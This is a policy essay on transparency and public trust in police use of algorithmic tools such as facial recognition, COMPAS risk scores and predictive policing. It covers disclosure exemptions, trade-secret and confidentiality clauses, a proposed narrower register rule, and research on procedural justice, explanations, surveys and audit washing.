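In Britain, section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets the police withhold information only if releasing it is likely to cause harm and they judge that this harm outweighs the public interest in release. An outside regulator, the Information Commissioner, can overrule them. The Metropolitan Police refused to give Garbett the number of officers at live facial recognition deployments in London. The number planned for a future deployment might help somebody who wants to cause trouble, but last year's total would be of little use to them, and the public needs it to judge what the cameras cost.

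Both countries also let agencies refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. This makes sense for questions about a person. If police said no to everyone who was not under surveillance, a refusal to answer would reveal who was. It makes much less sense for questions about a type of equipment. When Privacy International, a campaign group, asked British police forces about devices that track mobile phones, the forces would neither confirm nor deny having any, although public documents already suggested that some had bought them. A tribunal sided with the police in 2019.

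The forces' best argument was that if most of them admitted having the device, offenders could work out which areas did not have it. But the public already knows which forces use live facial recognition.

The American AI inventories have a looser rule. The executive order that created them in 2020 told agencies to publish them subject to laws and policies protecting sensitive law enforcement information, among other things. White House guidance from 2024, which a new administration replaced the following year, required agencies to publish totals that included any systems they left out of the inventories, so the public could at least see how many such systems there were.

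Withheld answers can also look like missing ones. A blank may mean that nobody did a risk assessment, while "withheld" means that the agency has an answer and will not publish it. Das and colleagues had to sort the inventories' answers into six kinds, including "blank", "unknown" and "withheld", and they recommend that the public files show these distinctions.

### Trade secrets and confidentiality clauses

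The best-known American ruling on secret scoring software concerns sentencing rather than policing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting. The judge mentioned his high score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the program's maker, Northpointe, treated how it weighed each factor as a trade secret.

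In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant. It reasoned that he could check whether the answers fed into COMPAS were correct, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It also required future reports containing a COMPAS score to warn judges about the program's secret weights and about doubts over how it treated minorities.

Loomis could check the answers to see whether the program had counted his arrests correctly, but not whether it had given each arrest too much weight. The warning has a similar limit, because a judge who knows the weights are secret still cannot tell whether they are wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court, which had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief, did not understand COMPAS well enough.

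Idaho took the opposite approach in 2019. Its law on pretrial risk scores opens the records behind the scores to public inspection and bars makers from using trade secrecy to block a defendant's request for those records. Makers could refuse to sell on these terms. A milder rule would keep the code secret but require makers to publish everything else, since a competitor cannot copy a program from its error rate. If a defendant needs the code, a court can order the defence to keep it confidential, as in the *Pickett* case.

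Police can also promise secrecy in a contract. The most extreme known examples are the agreements that local police had to sign with the FBI to get cell-site simulators, which imitate a phone mast to locate mobile phones. The agreement signed by the sheriff's office in Erie County, New York, required the office to seek the dismissal of a case, if the FBI asked, rather than reveal information about the device. In Baltimore in 2014, a judge threatened a detective with contempt for refusing to explain how police had found a phone, and the prosecutors withdrew the evidence instead of answering. Another detective testified in 2015 that the city's police had used the technology about 4,300 times.

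Such clauses can therefore lose the police convictions as well as keep information from defendants. A confidentiality clause does not normally override a disclosure law, but officials who have signed one may fear being sued and refuse requests that they should grant. Legislators can prevent this by making void any clause that conflicts with the disclosure law. A police force can also state its disclosure duties in the tender, so that sellers know them before they bid.

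### Whether publication helps offenders

Publishing a fact helps an offender if it tells them something new that they can act on in time. The invented risk formula from earlier adds points for arrests, for being under 25 and for changes of address. People can't change their age or undo an arrest to lower their score, but they could avoid registering a new address, so publishing that part of the formula carries some risk.

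Studies of other crime-fighting tools suggest that disclosure rules should treat a tool's existence differently from its location. LoJack is a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Thieves knew that some cars had one but could not tell which. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found in 1998 that car theft fell sharply in American cities where LoJack became available, while other crimes changed little. Public knowledge of the device probably made it more effective, as long as its location stayed secret.

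In Britain, where the locations of speed cameras are public, a 2017 study by the economist Cheng Keat Tang found that accidents fell by 17 to 39% within 500 metres of a camera. Further away, the benefit disappeared and there were signs of more collisions, which suggests that drivers slowed down for the camera and then sped up. Whether to publish a location therefore depends on whether police want to prevent crime at that spot or catch people who do not expect a camera.

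London's police put up signs where they use live facial recognition, and their cameras still led to 962 arrests in a year. This shows that a tool can remain useful to the police when they disclose its existence, location and results, though it doesn't show how many wanted people saw the signs and turned back.

None of these studies covered the publication of error rates or audits, so they are only indirect evidence that publication is harmless. Police who claim that publication helps offenders should be able to explain how, and give examples if it has already happened.

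### Narrower exceptions

Wiretapping is more secret than most of the software police use, yet American federal law requires considerable disclosure about it. A judge has to approve each wiretap. The people named in the order must normally be notified within 90 days after the wiretap ends, though a judge can postpone this. The federal courts also publish yearly figures on wiretaps, including how many led to arrests and convictions. These rules keep a wiretap secret from suspects while it is running and still let the public see how often police use the method.

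Other information can be released late or in less detail. In 2017 a New York judge ordered the city's police to give the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, past output from their crime forecasting software. Old forecasts would hardly help anyone plan a crime. Police could also publish the number of gunshot sensors in each neighbourhood but withhold the addresses, because vandals might attack the sensors or threaten the people who host them. Residents have a reason to know which neighbourhoods police monitor. When Wired magazine analysed a leaked list of sensor locations in 2024, it found that most of the people living near them were Black or Latino.

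Article 49(4) of the AI Act puts every police entry in the closed section. A narrower version might read:

1. Police register each system in the public section, with the same details as any other public authority.
2. They may withhold a particular fact if publishing it would probably help someone to evade detection, endanger a person or damage a live investigation, and if this harm outweighs the public's interest in knowing.
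3. They may not withhold a system's existence, maker, purpose, error rates or audit findings unless the supervising authority agrees.
4. They enter every withheld fact in the closed section, with a reason specific to that fact. The supervising authority can read all of it and order publication.
5. Each decision to withhold lapses after 12 months unless police renew it with fresh reasons.
6. The public entry marks each gap as "withheld" and gives the ground. Once a year, police publish the number of facts withheld on each ground.

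Suppose police have a new way of finding hidden online accounts, and offenders would change their behaviour if they knew it existed. Under the third rule, the supervising authority could agree to keep even its existence secret. Police would have to return a year later with fresh reasons, which they would not have if a trial had revealed the method in the meantime. The system would appear in the yearly count from the start, so the public would know that police were withholding something. Defendants would keep their separate right to evidence, and a judge could restrict who saw it.

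The rules could still fail if police gave the same reason for everything, as the US Justice Department did when it justified 32 classifications with one sentence. The supervising authority should reject reasons that would fit any system. It might also come to trust the police too much, since it would hear mainly from them. To guard against this, it could publish how many decisions to withhold it had examined and how many it had overturned. It could also let a journalist or campaign group appeal to a court against any omission from the public register. The judge could read the withheld fact in private before deciding.

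## Why public trust matters and whether these safeguards earn it

Tests, audits and disclosure take police time and money, and sometimes embarrass the police. A common argument for using them anyway is that police cannot work without public trust and that these safeguards will help them earn it. The evidence that police need trust is fairly good, but there is much less evidence that these safeguards create it.

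### What police need from the public

Police learn about many crimes only because someone reports them. Detectives need witnesses who will give a statement and testify months later, and officers on the street need most people to obey them without force. UNICRI's *Decoding Transparency* (2026), a guide for police from the United Nations' crime research institute, reports that people who trust the police more are more likely to defer to officers, help them voluntarily and obey the law.

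These are correlations, so they do not show that trust causes cooperation. People in safe, wealthy areas may both trust the police and have little reason to break the law.

A sudden loss of trust is a better test of whether trust affects how often people call the police. In 2005 a newspaper revealed that off-duty police officers in Milwaukee had beaten a Black man, Frank Jude. In 2016 the sociologists Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk estimated that residents made about 22,000 fewer 911 calls in the year after the story, with more than half of the drop in Black neighbourhoods. Michael Zoorob replied in 2020 that the effect disappeared without the last week of data, which was unusual. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk stood by their finding.

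Trust may also not be enough to make people cooperate with the police. *Trust, Risk and Public Willingness to Cooperate with the Police* found that trust promotes cooperation only when people do not feel personally vulnerable. A witness to a shooting who thinks the police are fair may still stay silent because she fears the gunman's friends.

### Procedural justice

Procedural justice is the theory that people accept authority when they judge its procedures fair, even when the outcome goes against them. The American psychologist Tom Tyler did the best-known work on how it applies to the police. The theory has four elements, and software can interfere with each:

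| Element | What an officer can do | What software can change |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Listen to the person's side | Nobody can dispute a match they have not heard about |
| Neutrality | Apply the same rules to everyone | Error rates may differ between groups |
| Respect | Be polite and explain the stop | The officer may not know why the alert came |
| Trustworthy motives | Show concern for people's safety | A score has no motives to judge |

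In the 1980s Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. Interviewees' views of legitimacy depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on whether they got the result they wanted.

Experiments have given mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, researchers randomly chose half of 60 roadside breath-testing operations for officers to follow a script based on the four elements. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, which is why UNICRI says that even one brief encounter can improve trust. But only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire. In a similar experiment in Scotland, drivers who met officers using the new approach were less satisfied than other drivers.

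In a larger trial published in 2022, David Weisburd and colleagues randomly assigned 120 crime hot spots in three American cities to officers with or without a week's training in procedural justice. The trained officers made far fewer arrests, and recorded crime fell by 14% compared with the other hot spots. Residents were less likely to say that the police harassed people, but they did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate. The training may therefore have worked, though perhaps not in the way the theory predicts.

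This is close to the main criticism of the theory, which the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep set out in 2017. Many surveys show that people who feel fairly treated also trust the police and say they obey the law. Far fewer studies show that changing how officers behave changes what people later do. Distrust could also be part of the reason people feel unfairly treated, since someone who already dislikes the police will probably judge the same stop more harshly.

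There is also a moral objection, because courtesy can lead people to accept decisions they ought to challenge. An officer who stops a man over a wrong face match can listen to him, explain the alert and apologise. The man may go home satisfied, even though the software could wrongly match him again next week.

### Trust and trustworthiness

People's trust in the police or their software is different from trustworthiness, which is whether the police or the software deserve that trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that more trust is a poor goal, because people need to trust the trustworthy and distrust everyone else.

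| | The system is reliable enough for its use | The system is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | Police get useful help and public support | Errors go unchallenged |
| People distrust it | Police lose a useful tool | People check its results or refuse to use it |

*Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021) describes the same distinction in research on technology. People waste a capable system when they trust it too little and misuse an incapable one when they trust it too much.

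Trust in an unreliable system does harm because it leads people to check the system's results less. Suppose that face recognition software produces 100 leads, 20 of them wrong, and that officers who check every lead catch 15 of the wrong ones. If the officers come to trust the software and check only half of the leads, they will catch seven or eight. The number of wrong leads they act on rises from five to 12 or 13, although the software is no worse. Trust can also lead magistrates to check less before approving a warrant, and councillors before renewing a contract.

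A study showing that a safeguard raises trust is therefore not enough for police and lawmakers, who also need to know whether trust rises more for good systems than for bad ones.

### Comparing an officer with an algorithm

Hobson and colleagues recruited 642 people in the UK through an online panel in November 2020. Each read one of eight short stories. In half of them a police sergeant decided whether to search some suspicious men, and in the others an inspector decided whether to send more officers to a crime hotspot. The sergeant or inspector relied on either experience or an algorithm, and always chose to act. The action then either failed or succeeded, for example by finding items that could be used in a crime.

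Participants rated how far they trusted the decision. The researchers combined the answers into a score on which zero is about average:

| Decision | Officer's own judgement | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Search the men | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Send officers to the hotspot | 0.19 | −0.41 |

People trusted the algorithm much less than a human for the hotspot decision, but trusted the two almost equally for the stop and search decision. The researchers suggest that the British public knows about racial bias in stop and search and may therefore be more willing to let a machine decide. This is a guess, because they did not ask participants for their reasons.

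The study's abstract says that people also saw the algorithm's decisions as less fair, but in the detailed results, fairness ratings did not differ significantly overall. This is because people rated the algorithm as less fair for the hotspot and slightly fairer for the search.

The effect of success is more worrying. A good outcome raised the trust score by 0.46, about as much for the algorithm as for the officer. People also judged successful decisions to be less biased, although the story contained no new information about bias. One search that turns up a crowbar is very weak evidence of how good a method is, because even a bad method sometimes succeeds.

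People who read about an algorithm succeeding were more willing to support police algorithms in general than people who read about one failing. A police force could therefore win support for a poor system by publicising its few successes.

The participants were younger than the population, and two thirds were women. They also rated a fictional story minutes after reading it, so the results may not last or apply to someone an officer has actually searched.

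### Who runs the software

In the United States, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, surveyed 4,198 adults between November 2021 and January 2022. They asked each person to imagine that a police agency was considering an AI tool, and varied three details at random:

- The agency was either the local sheriff's office or the FBI.
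- The tool either predicted where crime would happen or looked for misconduct by officers.
- Half of the descriptions added that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly more willing to pay taxes for the tool or share their data if the sheriff would be using it. But support for the plan hardly differed, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both just below the midpoint. Most of the preference for sheriffs came from Republicans, and strong Democrats trusted the FBI slightly more. Since most American sheriffs are Republicans, people may have been reacting to politics as well as to how local the agency was.

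The warning about resources and expertise had no measurable effect on average trust, even though the agency was admitting that it was not ready. Participants may have skimmed the warning or credited the agency for its honesty. But if the finding holds up, the public is ignoring something that strongly affects whether a system is safe to use.

An agency can hardly rely on public reaction to tell it that it is unprepared. An auditor has to check.

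### What explanations do to trust

The Dutch police have an online tool that advises people whether to report suspected fraud. It may tell a customer whose parcel has not arrived that the web shop is on a list of trustworthy sellers, or that it is too early to file a report.

In *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2021) built a mock version of the tool and asked people to use it to report an online fraud. Everyone received the same recommendation. Some people got no explanation with it, while others got a description of the procedure, the reasons for that particular recommendation, or both.

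Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, an early news item about the project, said that explaining the reasons for the specific decision raised trust substantially, while explaining the procedure raised it only slightly. According to the researchers' own summary, however, explanations greatly increased trust in the first experiment, with 717 people, but there was "limited variation" between the types. In the second, with 1,005 people, telling participants what they could do instead had a small further effect.

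The news item also suggested that better reasons could reduce the share of people who ignored advice not to report from 72% to 9.4%. The first figure seems to describe real users of the tool, and the second comes from the experiment. Someone who has really lost €300 has a much stronger motive to file a report anyway, so the improvement in practice would probably be smaller.

The published version, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), confirms that any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. It suggests that people may respond to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an explanation that explains very little might work nearly as well as a good one.

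The experiments gave everyone the same recommendation, so they could not show whether explanations helped people recognise bad advice. If the tool wrongly recommends that a fraud victim not file a report, a convincing explanation makes it more likely that the police never hear of the crime.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) examined the quality of decisions made by retired police officers and members of the public using a predictive policing system that gave explanations in text, pictures or both. The combined explanations increased the retired officers' trust but did not lead to better decisions.

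Explanations have to be specific enough for people to spot mistakes in them. A fraud victim who is told "Our system has assessed your case" has nothing to check, but one who is told "This shop is on our list of trustworthy sellers" can reply that the website was a copy of the real shop's.

*Explaining why the computer says no* (2023) concludes that making a government algorithm accessible is not enough to foster trust without an explanation. So publishing technical information in an algorithm register may do little to build trust among ordinary residents, few of whom will read it.

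Transparency could still increase trust indirectly. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government* summarises Esther Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral research, which found that public bodies often improve their systems when they have to show them to others. If the police do the same, they will become more trustworthy first, and any increase in public trust will come later.

### What people say in surveys

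Surveys in Britain find that most people support police use of AI. CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (2025) surveyed an online panel of 10,114 people aged 14 and over between April and June 2025, and found that 61% supported police use of AI and 19% opposed it. CENTRIC is a research centre that also develops accountability tools for police AI, so it has some interest in finding demand for them. According to POST, a 2025 Home Office survey found that 64% of people supported police face recognition and 11% opposed it. Their main worries were misuse and data security.

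Public support for police use of AI depends on the task and on whether the AI makes the decision or only supports it. In the CENTRIC survey, 55% trusted the police to use AI to support their decisions, but only 36% trusted AI to make policing decisions itself. While 62% accepted using AI to find people who sexually exploit children, only 27% accepted letting it answer emergency calls. A single figure for "AI in policing" is therefore a poor guide to whether people would accept a particular system.

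People can also support a police technology without trusting the police. UNICRI cites a comparison in which Americans accepted surveillance technology more readily than people in Britain and Australia, but trusted their police less. CENTRIC likewise found that support for AI did not closely follow trust in the police across the UK's regions.

CENTRIC asked which measures would give people considerable or very high trust in police use of AI:

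| Measure | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Effective accountability | 40.0% |
| Close monitoring | 38.5% |
| Enforced changes after harm | 33.4% |
| Compensation and redress | 33.3% |
| Explanation and justification | 30.4% |

Even the most popular measure convinced fewer than half of respondents. Explanation was the least popular, though it greatly increased trust in the Dutch experiments. Both results may be right, because a general promise to explain AI is less useful than a reason for the advice somebody has just received. But people may also be bad at predicting what will change their minds.

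Three quarters of people surveyed wanted police AI to go through a compulsory accountability process before use. Fewer than a fifth thought there was enough accountability now, yet 53% trusted the police to use AI accountably. At least a third of the sample must therefore have had some other basis for their trust than confidence in existing accountability, which may include experience of good policing.

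These answers show that lawmakers could require independent oversight without much public opposition, but not that oversight would raise trust or that people could tell a strict audit from a weak one. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing with an "accountability process" in a survey. Asking whether police should switch off face recognition for six months while experts test it, even if some suspects escape in the meantime, would be a harder test of their support.

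### Differences between ethnic groups

National averages can hide the views of the people most exposed to a system's errors. About 10% of CENTRIC's sample was Black. If only 30% of Black respondents had supported police AI, support of about 65% among everyone else would still have produced the overall figure of 61%. CENTRIC collected the data needed for this comparison, but its public summary gives no results by ethnic group.

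Schiff and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which white people were up to six times as likely as others to support number-plate readers, and more likely to support live facial recognition. In their own survey, Black Americans favoured crime prediction less, relative to software that looks for police misconduct, than other respondents did. But this difference was only just statistically significant, and there was no significant difference in trust or in willingness to pay or share data.

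A police force should survey enough people from each group to report their views separately. With 100 Black respondents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about three.

Majority approval also doesn't make an error rate fair to a minority. Software that wrongly picks out Black women far more often than white men is unfair no matter how many people say they are comfortable with it.

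### Disclosure where people already distrust the police

UNICRI warns that disclosure is more likely to build trust where people already have some confidence in the police. Someone who expects officers to lie may dismiss a favourable report as propaganda and treat an unfavourable one as proof that their distrust was justified. A new web page about these systems may therefore build the least trust in the neighbourhoods with the worst experience of policing, even if those neighbourhoods have the most cameras.

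People who trust the police can also react badly to disclosure. Schiff and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment in which reading about number-plate readers lowered trust among people whose trust had been high. Disclosure can remind people of surveillance they had not been thinking about.

Neither finding justifies secrecy. Defendants need to know about a face match whether or not disclosure improves the reputation of the police. But a force that promises its officers that openness will make them popular may abandon openness if the first reactions are hostile.

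UNICRI's practical advice would avoid some of these problems:

- Talk to residents before choosing a system, while they can still affect the decision.
- Give most people a short explanation in plain language, and specialists the performance figures.
- Hold meetings in person, since websites and social media may work less well.
- Say what the police are withholding, and why.
- Admit mistakes quickly and describe what the police will do about them.

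This advice comes mainly from interviews with 52 experts, along with some experiments, so police should treat it as informed opinion, but it is sensible. British police chiefs kept quiet about bias in the national face database, and when the bias became public they had to explain why they had not disclosed it, as well as the bias itself.

UNICRI recommends that police share positive, truthful stories about what AI has achieved. This recommendation needs more care, because Hobson's experiment suggests that even a true story can mislead.

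Police could avoid this by publishing each success with the relevant totals. For example, with invented figures, the announcement "Our cameras found a man wanted for rape" could continue, "This year they have scanned 200,000 faces and led to 30 arrests and four mistaken stops. In our last test they missed half of the people on the watchlist." The longer announcement is less impressive, but residents could use it to decide whether the cameras are worth having.

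### Whether audits create trust that nobody has earned

Critics worry that audit washing, where a weak audit lends credibility to a bad system, could increase trust in the police without making them more trustworthy.

Some evidence for this worry comes from outside policing. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about AI systems with and without a certification label. The label increased people's trust and willingness to use the systems, particularly when the stakes were high. This is good if only reliable systems can get the label, but if unreliable ones can get it too, the label makes people less careful when mistakes would do the most harm.

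The closest evidence on policing comes from a Dutch experiment that UNICRI describes. Telling people that an independent outside body oversaw the police's predictive algorithms significantly increased trust. Telling them about legal safeguards did not, and neither did telling them about both. The last result is odd, because these people had also heard about the oversight. The extra text may have distracted them, or one of the results may be due to chance, so police should not rely heavily on the finding.

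These experiments on policing tested explanations, success stories, local control and the existence of oversight, but none gave people audit findings or a certificate to judge. They therefore cannot show whether audits and certificates raise trust in the police, or whether people trust a system less after a bad audit.

Defenders of audits reply that publishing failures guards against unearned trust. If people regularly see systems fail audits, they have more reason to trust one that passes. A bad result should lower trust in that system, and police should not count that loss of trust as a failure of the audit.

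The reply is sound only if the failures are published. Some employers in New York paid for audits of their hiring software and then did not publish them, and police forces could do the same. Kalaycı, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap through Proactive Transparency*, point out that people depend on an institution both to perform well and to disclose information credibly. If an auditor publishes every result directly, people depend much less on the police for credible disclosure, because the police can respond to the results but cannot leave out the worst ones.

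Researchers could test whether audits raise public trust only when the results justify it. They could describe the same face recognition system to four randomly assigned groups. One group would hear nothing about an audit, and another would see a certificate with no results. A third would read a strict audit that found few errors, and the last would read an equally strict audit that found many. With 1,000 people in each group, the researchers could detect fairly small differences in trust.

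If people use audits sensibly, their trust should be highest after the good audit, lowest after the bad one, and little changed by the empty certificate. If the empty certificate raises trust as much as the good audit does, police have little reason to pay for a strict audit unless the law requires one.
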